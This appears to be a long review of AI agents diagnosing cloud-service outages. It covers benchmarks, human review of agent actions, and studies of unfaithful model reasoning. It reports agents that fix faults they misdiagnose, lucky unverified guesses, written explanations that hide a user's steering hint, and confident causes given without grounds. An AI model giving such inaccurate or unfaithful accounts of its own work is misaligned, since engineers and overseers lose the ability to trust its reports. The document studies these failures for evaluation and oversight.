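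Nine trials is very few, but there is also evidence from production. In *Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks*, Chraim, Janzing and Evans (2026) built a causal graph partly by testing whether one kind of network event helps to predict another. On 35 labelled incidents at a major cloud provider, their system recalled the correct root cause in 30 and matched it exactly in 26. Observed data can evidently locate many faults, but an engineer who knows that the payment database is at fault must still decide whether to cut its connections, restart it or give it more memory.

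Zhao and colleagues report that no causal method performs best in every setting and that results on synthetic systems transfer poorly to real ones. They also argue that when the evidence fits several causes equally well, handing the incident to a person should count as a correct outcome. Most tests would score it as a failure to answer.

### Agents that fix what they misdiagnose

A working fix is weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it, as the restart of the payment service showed. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap can be between an agent's success at fixing a fault and its success at diagnosing it. They used simulated gene networks, in which they knew the true fault and could compute the result of every possible experiment, whether or not an agent ran it. Each network had 20 genes, three observable traits and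 one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent ran experiments, committed to a diagnosis, and then proposed a change to bring the traits back to their healthy range.

Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored all 20 but correctly diagnosed only 7. A likely reason for the gap is that changing a gene downstream of the fault can compensate for it, much as extra memory would keep the payment service running for a while despite its unbounded cache.

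The agents mostly had the evidence they needed. The available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 networks. In some networks, faults other than the true one also fitted the first observation, but an experiment could rule out at least one of them. Agents ran such an experiment before the diagnosis in 91% of sessions on these networks, yet they got only 30% of those diagnoses right. One agent tested its suspect gene in three ways, and each result favoured the true fault. It ran 14 more experiments, still diagnosed the suspect gene as the fault, and then restored the network.

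Gogleva's team tested where the reasoning failed by giving seven models the log of a real session and two candidate causes. When the log also listed what each cause predicted for every experiment, the models chose correctly 88–100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to 51–74%. When shown a single result for which both causes predicted nearly the same reading, the models said that it couldn't distinguish the causes in only 30–53% of cases. Otherwise, they usually picked the cause whose prediction was numerically closer. An agent with this habit would confidently choose between too few servers and an overloaded database based on a small fluctuation in a graph.

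Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the gene that was the true cause diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that only raised it or only lowered it. This may be partly because agents that already suspected the right gene tested it more thoroughly. On a live service, an agent can rarely make a suspected cause worse on purpose. But before it runs a query, it can state what results it would expect if each candidate were the true cause, and an engineer can check those predictions quickly.

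The simulated genes had invented names, so the models couldn't use anything they had learned in training, whereas an operations agent knows a great deal about how databases fail. That knowledge should narrow the gap between fixing and diagnosing, and newer models may narrow it further. But a downstream fix can mask a fault in software, as it can in the simulation.

### Reasons on paper and reasons in the model

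An agent can also name the right cause without checking it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose cloud failures, describes one that correctly blamed a mismatch between a selector and a label, two settings that must agree before traffic can reach a program. The agent never directly verified the mismatch. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data systems, calls this a lucky guess. The guess does no harm in that incident, but a company that counts it as a success will overestimate how well the agent will do when the cause is not the usual one.

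An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. An unfaithful explanation can still cite sound evidence. For example, an agent might list sound evidence that the new release caused the incident, when it actually blamed the release because someone remarked in the incident chat that it looked suspicious.

Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a suggestion that the user favours answer C. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the range as 1–20%, apparently for the same study, so these figures are uncertain.

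Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models (those with publicly available parameters), using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion less often than average, at 53.9%. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

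For an on-call engineer, the most relevant result may be that a keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answers, which are what engineers in a hurry read. Suppose an engineer types "probably the new release?" and the agent returns a page of evidence that the release is to blame. She'll naturally take this as independent confirmation. But if her remark steered the agent, the page mostly repeats her own guess with graphs added, and she probably won't learn that from the answer.

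Training could make an agent's explanations even less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites experiments in which rewarding only correct answers during reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. A vendor that rewards its agent only for naming the right root cause might see a similar drop.

Faithfulness matters less than it first appears for deciding whether to act, because the engineer needs to know whether the evidence supports the cause, and she can check that without knowing what went on inside the model. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even when it isn't strictly faithful. Faithfulness matters most for claims the engineer would otherwise take on trust, such as "the database was considered and ruled out". For these, the log of the agent's tool calls is better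 evidence than its prose, since it shows whether the agent queried the database. *JustDiag!* (2026) proposes building the whole diagnosis around such a record, including the evidence, the alternatives, the unresolved contradictions, and whether the agent stopped because it had an answer or because it had no other way to look for one.

Even a complete record can contain a false reassurance that the agent accepted. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models C and C++ functions to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program, some of them deliberately false. When a note falsely stated that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. If operations agents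 behave the same way, a monitoring tool that wrongly reports that a database is healthy is more dangerous than one that wrongly reports a fault. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model and about half as much for a second, though the second gain wasn't statistically significant.

### The engineer who no longer diagnoses by hand

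Suppose an agent handles 19 of every 20 incidents and an on-call engineer gets the other one. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described people in the same position in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hard ones. People then face those tasks with less practice than before.

Diagnostic knowledge fades without frequent use, and people build it by trying things and seeing the results. An engineer who spent years finding slow queries by hand may be very good at reviewing an agent's diagnosis, but her successor, who has only approved diagnoses, has had no chance to learn what a wrong one looks like. Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have.

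The engineer also doesn't know the system's current state. Plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. starts with the agent's summary and has little time to look further, so she will probably first understand the incident as the agent describes it.

Bainbridge called the human monitor's task impossible. If a company uses a machine because it weighs more evidence faster than a person can, the person can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. She also cited studies showing that nobody can stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. This second problem applies much less to an engineer who gets a page for each approval than to one supervising an agent that acts alone.

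Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody notices it getting worse until it is out of control. For example, if an agent restarted the payment servers whenever memory ran high, each restart would count as a success even as the restarts became more frequent.

Bainbridge's remedy was practice, either through short periods of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. A company could have engineers diagnose some minor incidents before they see the agent's answer, or replay old ones. This takes time, which is hardest to justify when the agent is doing well, but that is when Bainbridge thought training might matter most. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looked for the ironies she described in three modern domains, and a blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies her paper to AI agents with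 human monitors.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways that people and automation fail together. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when an engineer approves a restart without opening the evidence. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, often because of false alarms. Abuse is automating a task without considering the effect on the people left in charge. An example would be a manager who cuts the on-call team because "the agent does the diagnosis" and leaves one tired engineer to approve everything.

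Engineers may ignore even an agent that looks accurate, because false alarms can outnumber correct diagnoses when a cause is rare. Suppose the database is at fault in 5% of incidents. The agent blames it in 90% of those, and wrongly blames it in 10% of the rest. When the agent blames the database, it is right only 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, of the time. An engineer who finds it wrong about two times in three will soon ignore its database diagnoses, including the correct ones.

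The right amount of trust therefore depends on the type of diagnosis. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve someone's goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They also require resolution, meaning that trust changes as much as capability does, and specificity, meaning that trust attaches to particular functions of the system.

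Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses 95% of configuration errors and 50% of memory leaks, and handles twice as many configuration errors as memory leaks. It is right 80% of the time overall. An engineer who gives every diagnosis an 80% chance of being right is calibrated on average, but she checks the agent's work too much on configuration errors and too little on memory leaks. If its explanations sound equally confident in both cases, they won't help her correct this, but a record of its accuracy by incident type would.

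Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. An engineer may approve a fix she doubts because she has no time to check it. Zhao and colleagues suggest watching for very short reviews and unopened evidence as signs of automation bias, and requiring reviewers to view the evidence before approving a fix. But having to open a graph doesn't make a reviewer think about it. The experiments on engineers are a better guide to what makes reviewers think about the evidence.

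### When a review is worth its cost

Review catches some bad actions, but it also blocks some good ones and delays everything. Let q be the chance that the agent's action helps, B the benefit if it does, and H the harm if it doesn't. A reviewer stops a share c of the bad actions and wrongly stops a share f of the good ones, and the delay costs D. Without a review, the expected value of the action is:

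qB − (1 − q)H

With a review, it becomes:

q(1 − f)B − (1 − q)(1 − c)H − D

Subtracting the first from the second shows that review is worth having when:

(1 − q)cH > qfB + D

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when she blocks good actions, plus the harm caused by waiting. The formula assumes that a blocked action doesn't happen. If the reviewer replaces it with a better one, review is worth more.

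The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a real service. The unit is the loss from one minute of outage. With q = 0.9, B = 60, f = 0.05 and D = 10, the loss from review is 0.9 × 0.05 × 60 + 10 = 12.7 in every row. The last two columns compare the action with leaving the incident to people, which counts as zero.

| Harm of a bad action (H) | Share of bad actions stopped (c) | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Value without review | Value with review |
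|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 12.7 | −46 | −8.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 12.7 | 44 | 36.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 12.7 | −46 | −48.7 |

In the first row, the benefits of review far outweigh its drawbacks. In the second row, a bad action does a tenth of the harm, so the drawbacks of the same review outweigh its benefits and the company should let the agent act without it. In the third row, the stakes are high but the reviewer approves nearly everything, so review adds delay and almost no protection.

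In the first row, the action has a negative expected value even with the review, so the company would do better to keep the agent from proposing it at all. The reviewer would have to stop about 59% of bad actions for the arrangement to break even. A company that asks only whether to add a human check could miss this, because the check does help.

Skill loss lowers c, the share of bad actions a reviewer stops. With H at 1,000 and q at 0.9, she needs to stop about 13% of bad actions for review to be worthwhile. That rises to 26% if q improves to 0.95, and to about 43% at 0.97. At 0.99, review would not be worthwhile even if she stopped every bad action. As the agent improves, the reviewer therefore has to catch a larger share of its bad actions, even though she gets less practice at it.

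The value of c also depends on what the reviewer checks. Suppose a one-minute look at the action stops 10% of bad actions, because some are plainly reckless. Checking the diagnosis too takes another ten minutes and stops a further 50%, including adding servers to an overloaded database. If H is 1,000, the extra check prevents harm worth 50 for a delay worth 10. If H is 100, it prevents harm worth only 5, so it isn't worth the delay.

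### Arguments for acting without review

One objection is that many mitigations work whatever the cause. This is true, and the formula allows for it, because q is the chance that the action helps and not the chance that the diagnosis is right. If d is the chance of a right diagnosis, q₁ the chance that the action helps when the diagnosis is right, and q₀ the chance when it is wrong, then:

q = dq₁ + (1 − d)q₀

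Diverting traffic away from a failing data centre may help 95% of the time whether or not the diagnosis is right, so the chance that it helps, q, is 0.95 however poor the diagnosis. Adding payment servers helps 95% of the time if the servers are the bottleneck and never if the database is. If the probability d that the agent has correctly blamed the servers is 0.8, q falls to 0.76. The argument for acting first is strong when the action is about as likely to help if the diagnosis is wrong (q₀) as if it is right (q₁). An engineer can often judge this by considering what the action would do if the agent were wrong.

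Delay also harms users, sometimes more than the bad action would. Suppose the main danger is lost data, which does 1,000 in harm at any hour, but the outage happens during a sale, when each minute does five times as much harm as on a quiet night. B rises to 300 and D to 50, so review, which was worthwhile on the quiet night, now does 63.5 in harm to prevent 50. In the extreme case of failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. A company can prepare for urgent cases by approving a narrow action in advance, ideally one that works under several diagnoses.

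People misdiagnose incidents too, like the App Engine developer who blamed a missing database index. A fair evaluation compares the agent's errors with those of the engineer who would otherwise decide. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an earlier expected-value analysis, makes this comparison for detecting failures by counting misses and false alarms for both. If an engineer working alone would choose the right action 80% of the time, an agent that does so 90% of the time may be the better choice, even though one in ten of its actions is bad.

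The engineer can still be useful as a reviewer if she catches only some of the agent's mistakes. How many she catches depends on whether she and the agent make different mistakes. If both read the same graphs and neither can see the database, they will tend to be wrong about the same incidents. A reviewer who catches most planted errors in an easy test could still catch few of the agent's errors in real incidents.

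Companies will find c hard to measure in production, since nobody may notice that an approved action was bad if the service recovers anyway. They could include wrong diagnoses in training exercises and count how many the engineers catch. Adding them to live incidents would be a mistake. It could cause outages, and Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if designers artificially raise its failure rate to keep them alert.

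## Tests of diagnosis on recorded failures

How safely a company can act on an agent's explanations depends partly on how often they are right. The cheapest way to measure this is an offline test, in which an agent diagnoses past failures. Researchers collect the telemetry or written reports, hide the cause, let the agent investigate, and compare its answer with the known cause. The agent can't harm customers during the test, and researchers can test different agents on the same failures.

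Researchers compare the agent's diagnosis either with a fault they injected themselves or with the cause engineers identified after a real incident. Injected faults have a certain cause but tend to be simpler than real ones. Engineers sometimes identify the wrong cause. The agent has only the recording and can't run new tests on the system. Its score also depends on the scoring rule, because an explanation can be partly right.

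### Component, mechanism and support

An explanation names a component, describes a mechanism and cites evidence. In the payment incident, where the new release contains a cache without a size limit, an agent might give any of these answers:

| Answer, and what the agent did | Right component? | Right mechanism? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The payment service's new database driver leaks connections." It never looked at the connections. | Yes | No | No |
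| "The payment release has an unbounded cache." It remembered a similar incident and checked neither the memory nor the code. | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Payment's memory use has risen since the release, but I can't tell which change is responsible." It compared old and new servers. | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| "Checkout is at fault because it retries too often." It counted the retries but not what preceded them. | No | No | Only in part |

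Every answer that names the payment release would justify the same rollback, but the explanation involving the driver would then send a developer to the wrong code. The agent that says it can't tell which change is responsible has done the best work, yet it would fail any test that requires a mechanism.

Lucky guesses, like the one about the cache, are common enough to affect rankings. According to *DataTrace*, the AgentLens study of coding agents found that 0.5% to 23.2% of passing runs, depending on the model, had reached the correct repair through a chaotic or unverified process. *DataTrace* also reports that the models ranked differently by pass rate than by process quality.

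### OpenRCA, then and now

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three software systems, with over 68 GB of telemetry. An agent may have to identify when a failure began, which component caused it and why. The telemetry is too large to fit into a language model's input, so Microsoft also built an agent to search it. According to *EviRCA* (2026), the agent's planner instructs an executor, which writes and runs Python programs on the raw data until the agent has an answer.

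When Microsoft released the benchmark in January 2025, this agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result, solving 38 failures, or 11.34%. GPT-4o solved 8.96%. According to LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, an answer scores one point if every element matches and zero otherwise. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Claude on the leaderboard's separate measure of partly correct answers.

Those scores are now out of date. LLM Stats gives a score of 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. That is about 117 failures diagnosed correctly, three times the original record. It lists no other model, so the figure doesn't show how much better Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would do. In November 2026, *DataTrace* reported that strong models still scored well under half.

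Some of the published scores are hard to compare. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) notes that one system, OpsAgent, trains on 60% of the benchmark's failures, which gives it an advantage over agents that haven't seen the data. Scores for two other systems, mABC and Flow-of-Action, come from a competitor's attempt to reproduce them. The same paper cites a study that ran the full benchmark on five models and sorted the models' mistakes into twelve types. The most common types occurred in both weaker and stronger models, and better prompts alone didn't eliminate them.

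Newer models score much higher on other tests, but the tests differ too. According to Hugging Face, Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 47% on the reliability tasks of ITBench-AA, in which an agent names the components responsible for an incident. An agent loses credit for naming anything besides the true cause, and longer investigations don't necessarily help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average and scored 30%, while the much cheaper Gemma 4 31B took 58 and scored 37%. A model also loses credit for naming the controller of Chaos Mesh, a program that injects faults, although it has arguably traced the causal chain further back than the answer key does.

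At the other extreme, Edge Delta's *Can AI find the commit that broke prod?* (2026) reports perfect scores for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon as of 24 October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.991, which is one miss in 108 attempts if each model tried each of the 36 scenarios three times. Edge Delta is a vendor, and its test is narrower than OpenRCA because the agent knows that a recent code change broke the service and has to pick it out from dozens. Current models are evidently very good at this, which is useful, since releases cause many outages. But an agent facing a real alert isn't told the kind of cause, and has to consider the possibility that nobody changed anything.

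OpenRCA may instead make agents look worse than they are, because its telemetry consists only of logs, metrics and traces. In the payment incident, the best clue is the release record, which an agent limited to those three kinds of data wouldn't have. Traversal argues more broadly in *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* that such benchmarks largely don't measure the hardest parts of diagnosis (causation, scale and system structure). Traversal is also a vendor and has an interest in playing down public scores.

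A test can also be too easy in ways its scores don't show. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined popular public datasets and found that in most of their cases the faulty service also had the most prominent symptom. An agent could pass by blaming the service that looked worst. That approach would give the wrong answer in the payment incident if retries made checkout look worse than payment.

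The agent with the best average score is not necessarily the best one for a particular company. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, chose between diagnostic methods by their results on some systems, then tested the choice on a system left out. The chosen method scored lower than the alternative on up to 5 of 11 subsystems, by as much as 24.8 percentage points of accuracy. A company choosing an agent would learn more from testing candidates on a few dozen of its own old incidents than from a public ranking.

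### Labelling the path as well as the cause

OpenRCA's answer key gives the cause of each failure but not how the failure spread. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this omission reduces diagnosis to something close to pattern matching. Their labelling method, PAVE, starts from faults that researchers injected. Because the researchers know what they changed, they can reconstruct the path from fault to symptom step by step.

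In the payment incident, the causal path would have five links, running from the cache to high memory use, garbage collection, slow payment calls, checkout timeouts and finally retries. A reduced version of the dataset, OperationsPAI's *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* (2026), scores both the root cause an agent names and the causal graph it draws. The graph's score is F1, which combines the share of the agent's links that are right with the share of the true links that the agent found. If an agent draws four links and three are right, those shares are 3/4 and 3/5, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. An agent that names the cache but draws no correct links would get full marks for the cause and zero for the graph.

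The new labels matter because *DataTrace* reports that a large share of the correct answers on OpenRCA 2.0 were ungrounded. An accuracy score from the older benchmark therefore probably overstates how often the agent could have justified its answer. But the labels depend on knowing the intervention, so researchers can't produce them in the same way for an ordinary outage, where engineers argue about the path.

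### How six open models went wrong

A path label can show that an agent's reasoning failed but not why. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, looked for the reasons by running 48,000 diagnoses, which took 228 days of computing time. OpenRCA's agent has to spot anomalies, write code and reason about causes, so a wrong answer may come from a programming error. Riddell and colleagues removed the first two tasks and tested only the reasoning.

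Conventional software turned the telemetry into alerts for unusual log lines, slow or failing calls, and metrics more than three standard deviations from their average. The researchers also made a map of each system showing which services call each other and which machine each runs on. The model then had to return three ranked hypotheses, each with a component, a type of fault, a path through the map and a justification.

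The study tested six open-weight models with 3 to 104 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, two sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3.3, Command R+ and a distilled DeepSeek-R1. In the simplest workflow, a model received all the alerts and the whole map and answered in one pass. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and calling a tool, such as one that lists a component's neighbours. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan first and revised it along the way. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't call tools, so it ran only in the single-pass workflow. The faults came from the GAIA dataset (152) and the Market part of the OpenRCA dataset (148).

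The best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, included the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses for 36% of the GAIA faults. The best result on Market was 8.8%. Random guessing would score about 6% on GAIA and 0.4% on Market, which has more components and three times as many fault types. If only the top-ranked hypothesis counts, the best scores drop to 31% on GAIA and 3.5% on Market.

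Working as an agent hardly improved these scores. The two strongest models did about equally well in ReAct and Plan-and-Execute, and often no better than in a single pass. The smallest model, Llama 3.2, did much worse as an agent. It had the right component in its top three for 31% of GAIA faults in a single pass, 23% in ReAct and 5% in Plan-and-Execute, where most of its runs ended in an error. This result counts only partly against operations agents, because all the evidence fitted into one prompt and the agents had nothing to gain from gathering more. Zhao and colleagues had attributed much of the agents' advantage to gathering evidence.

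The results also show how far apart the measures can be. These are the scores on Market in the ReAct workflow, counting any of the three hypotheses:

| Model | Right component | Right fault type | Both in one hypothesis | Valid path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 33% | 22% | 8.3% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 24% | 25% | 8.8% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 14% | 17% | 1.7% | 73% |
| Random guessing | 5% | 20% | 0.4% | not given |

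The small Qwen model was the best at finding the component but almost never gave a valid path, partly because it used its tools to explore the map in fewer than a quarter of its ReAct runs. Llama 3.3 nearly always consulted the map and usually gave a valid path, but typically from the wrong starting point. A company's choice between the two would depend on whether it tested only for the component or only for the path.

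A valid path is weak support, however. It means that every link exists on the map, so the fault could have travelled that way, but nobody checked whether it did.

Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of telemetry at a time. Without metrics, the models typically found the right component 7 to 15 percentage points less often. Without logs, they were worse at naming the type of fault. Without traces, they usually improved, by up to 7 points on the full hypothesis, apparently because the trace alerts were noisy and made the models focus only on which service called which. More evidence can make a diagnosis worse if the model can't tell which of it matters, as Datadog's engineers also found when more alarming results obscured the spike in Kafka's commit latency.

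To classify the errors, the researchers read samples of the models' reasoning and listed 16 types of failure. They then used GPT-5 to mark these failures in 3,073 records, which averaged about five each. The most common were claims without enough evidence. Models cited alerts that didn't exist, relied on evidence too weak for the conclusion, put events in the wrong order, or asserted causal links that neither the alerts nor the map supported. Other failures were specific to diagnosis, such as blaming the component that reports a symptom instead of its source, or misreading what a metric means. The last group were errors in running the investigation, such as treating an imagined tool result as real.

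Only some reasoning failures were associated with wrong answers. The clearest warning signs were fixing on one hypothesis early, repeating steps without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after later evidence contradicted it. When GPT-5 marked one of these, the share of correct answers was lower by at least 15 percentage points, and by at least 45% in relative terms. A reviewer can look for several of them in a log of tool calls without knowing the cause of the incident. For example, if every query after the second concerns the same service, the agent may have fixed on it too soon. These are only associations, though, and a hard incident could cause both a stalled investigation and a wrong answer.

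Surprisingly, records flagged for insufficient evidence were more often correct. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, which counted a record as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right and as flawed if any of them rested on thin evidence. A model that was confident in one good answer still had to supply two more, and these were often poorly supported. The study therefore doesn't show how much more likely a well-supported hypothesis is to be right than a poorly supported one.

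The accuracy figures are weak evidence about current agents. The researchers chose open models because companies may want to run diagnosis in-house for privacy, and none of the six was close to the frontier even when the study appeared in January 2026. Every test also had a single fault, and the GAIA set included time-shifted copies of rare faults. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the records GPT-5 had annotated and reported a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.92 out of 1. That level of agreement is reassuring, but the review covered only about 1% of the records.

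### When a wrong cause scores well

All of these tests have short answers that a program can compare with a key. Engineers read explanations in prose, which are harder to score. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports that engineers at Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian wrote after outages. They separated the stated cause and mitigation from the rest of each report, gave eight models a shortened description of the symptoms, and asked each model to write the cause and mitigation in its own words.

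The researchers scored the texts by how closely they matched what the engineers had written. BLEU and ROUGE-L count shared words and phrases, METEOR also accepts synonyms, and BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context. GPT-4.1 did best overall on causes, and Qwen 3 (32B) was the strongest open model. But every model's top-ranked answers averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 on BERTScore for every company's incidents, so a score near 80 does not distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

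For example, one of the reports covers an outage on 18 July 2022, when Google's support customers couldn't attach files to their cases for five and a half hours, though they could still open cases. A configuration change in the Global Service Load Balancer, the system that directs requests to servers, had made the upload service unreachable. The model answered that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database" that handled them.

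That answer scored well although it misses the cause. Tran and colleagues explain that descriptions of causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the consequence and B is what produced it. The description given to the model already contains A, so the model can repeat it and score points for the shared words. Only B is a diagnosis, and for B the model gave a list vague enough to fit almost any upload failure. Its mitigation was even vaguer: identify the root cause, implement a fix, keep users informed and hold a review. Google's engineers had switched off attachments and rolled back the change.

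A constructed example shows how badly this can go. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In its simplest form, the score is the harmonic mean of that sequence's share of each text, as in F1. Suppose the engineers wrote the ten-word explanation "file uploads failed due to a load balancer configuration change".

| Prediction | Shared words in order | Share of prediction | Share of reference | ROUGE-L |
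|---|---|---|---|---|
| "File uploads failed due to a database error" | 6 | 6/8 | 6/10 | 0.67 |
| "Someone misconfigured the load balancer" | 2 | 2/5 | 2/10 | 0.27 |

The wrong diagnosis scores more than twice as high as the right one. An engineer following it would start examining a healthy database.

The researchers checked 375 predicted causes by hand, 125 each from GPT-4.1, Qwen 3 (32B) and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, and judged 99 of them (26.4%) correct. Each model got between 32 and 34 right. Of the 99, only seven matched the engineers' account precisely, while 90 had the right idea but left out details and two contained factual errors. The share of explanations that a developer could use to repair the fault was therefore closer to 2% than to 26%.

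Overall, 25.9% of the proposed mitigations were correct, about the same as for causes, but GPT-4.1 got 49 mitigations right and only 34 causes. Assuming both samples contained the same incidents, it proposed a correct mitigation for at least 15 incidents whose cause it got wrong. Gogleva and colleagues found the same gap in simulated gene networks, though their test used actions and this one used written mitigations for real incidents.

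These percentages are not a fair estimate of what an operations agent can do, because the models had no telemetry and couldn't ask for any. Nothing in the upload report points to a load balancer, and an experienced engineer who saw only that description couldn't have named it either. The best answer would have been that the cause can't be determined from the description. But the researchers counted declining to answer as an error, and the models declined in only 16 of the 375 cases. An engineer who asks an agent for a quick opinion based on the ticket alone should expect it to name a cause almost every time, with or without grounds for one.

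The descriptions come from reports that engineers wrote after they knew the cause. The researchers deleted sentences that gave the cause away, but the remaining ones still reflect an engineer's later judgement about what was relevant, which makes the task easier than it was during the incident. However, a model could lose credit for naming a factor that the company chose not to disclose. The models may also have seen these public reports in training. Tran and colleagues think the low scores make heavy memorization unlikely, but they can't rule it out.

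The study appeared in October 2026. The newest model it tested was GPT-5.2, but the researchers didn't read that model's answers by hand. The BLEU score for the best of five predictions is also often lower than the score for the top-ranked prediction alone, which is impossible under the paper's definition. The manual reading doesn't depend on the BLEU figures and is the more useful result.

Showing GPT-4.1 five similar past incidents only slightly raised the BERTScores of the causes it gave. The increase could mean that its diagnoses improved, or only that its answers sounded more like the company's other reports.

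### Keeping the alternatives on record

Researchers can require the agent to record how it reached its diagnosis, then score both the diagnosis and the record. *JustDiag!*, published in June 2026, does this with a coordinating program and several specialist agents, such as ones for storage and networks. The coordinator proposes two to four hypotheses and breaks each into claims that telemetry could confirm or refute. If the hypothesis is that a flood of connections overloaded a server, one claim might be that connections rose before the load did.

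The specialists look up the relevant metrics and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The coordinator then gives each hypothesis h a score:

Score(h) = Σ (support for claim c − contradiction of claim c), summed over the claims c of h

Each mark's weight is its confidence multiplied by 1.5 for a high-priority claim, 1 for medium and 0.75 for low. A supporting mark with confidence 0.8 on a high-priority claim adds 1.2. The total grows as specialists reassess the same claims and isn't a probability, so a score of 60 in one incident doesn't mean more certainty than 20 in another.

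At the end of an investigation, the coordinator calls the case resolved if one hypothesis has strong support, specialists have assessed enough of its claims, and no important conflict or missing check remains. It calls the case provisionally resolved if minor ambiguity remains, and stalled if conflicts persist and no useful check is available. When a case stalls, the engineer still receives the leading hypothesis, the remaining alternatives, the evidence against each, and a suggestion for what to check next.

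The developers tested the system on 66 real incidents from a large data centre, using Gemini 3 Flash for the diagnosis. They compared it with a simpler version of the agent that lacked the claims and the competition between hypotheses. GPT-5.4 graded both versions against accounts written by the centre's engineers. The full system scored 57.7 out of 100 for its answers and 50.5 for its process, while the simpler version scored 51.0 and 44.0. The full system took 457 seconds per incident, compared with 316 for the simpler version.

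The improvement is plausible but not firmly established. Answer scores varied widely between incidents, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If the two sets of scores were independent, the 6.7-point difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Comparing the two versions on each incident could give a clearer result, but the paper reports no such test.

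The answer score also isn't a measure of accuracy. The formula is:

0.40 × correctness + 0.25 × evidence + 0.25 × causal coherence + 0.10 × actionability

A diagnosis that is completely wrong but well documented, coherent and practical could score 60, more than the full system's average. The judge can also give partial credit for a wrong final answer if the record keeps relevant alternatives, which favours a system designed to keep them. The process score has a similar bias. Two older agents, RCAgent and Flow-of-Action, scored over 40 for their answers but under 10 for their process. They don't export such a record, so their low process scores reflect the missing record more than bad reasoning.

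In a test on ten of the incidents, the developers removed the requirement to link findings to evidence. The process score fell from 53.8 to 35.4, while the answer score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1, a change small enough that it may be due to chance with ten incidents. An agent can evidently write an answer of nearly the same quality whether or not it shows the evidence, so an engineer can't infer the evidence from the quality of the writing.

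The system labeled 61 of the 66 incidents resolved and only three stalled, fewer than its design might suggest. The paper doesn't report how often the resolved diagnoses were correct, so an engineer can't tell from it how far to trust that label.

Two of the incidents suggest that the label "resolved" or "stalled" can mislead. In one, a surge of connections overwhelmed a server and caused disk problems as a side effect. The simpler version blamed the disks and declared the case resolved. The full system favoured the connections, which agrees with the engineers' account, but it reported the case as stalled because one check that would have separated this explanation from its closest rival was missing. An engineer reading that report would have had the right cause and a good reason to make one more check before acting.

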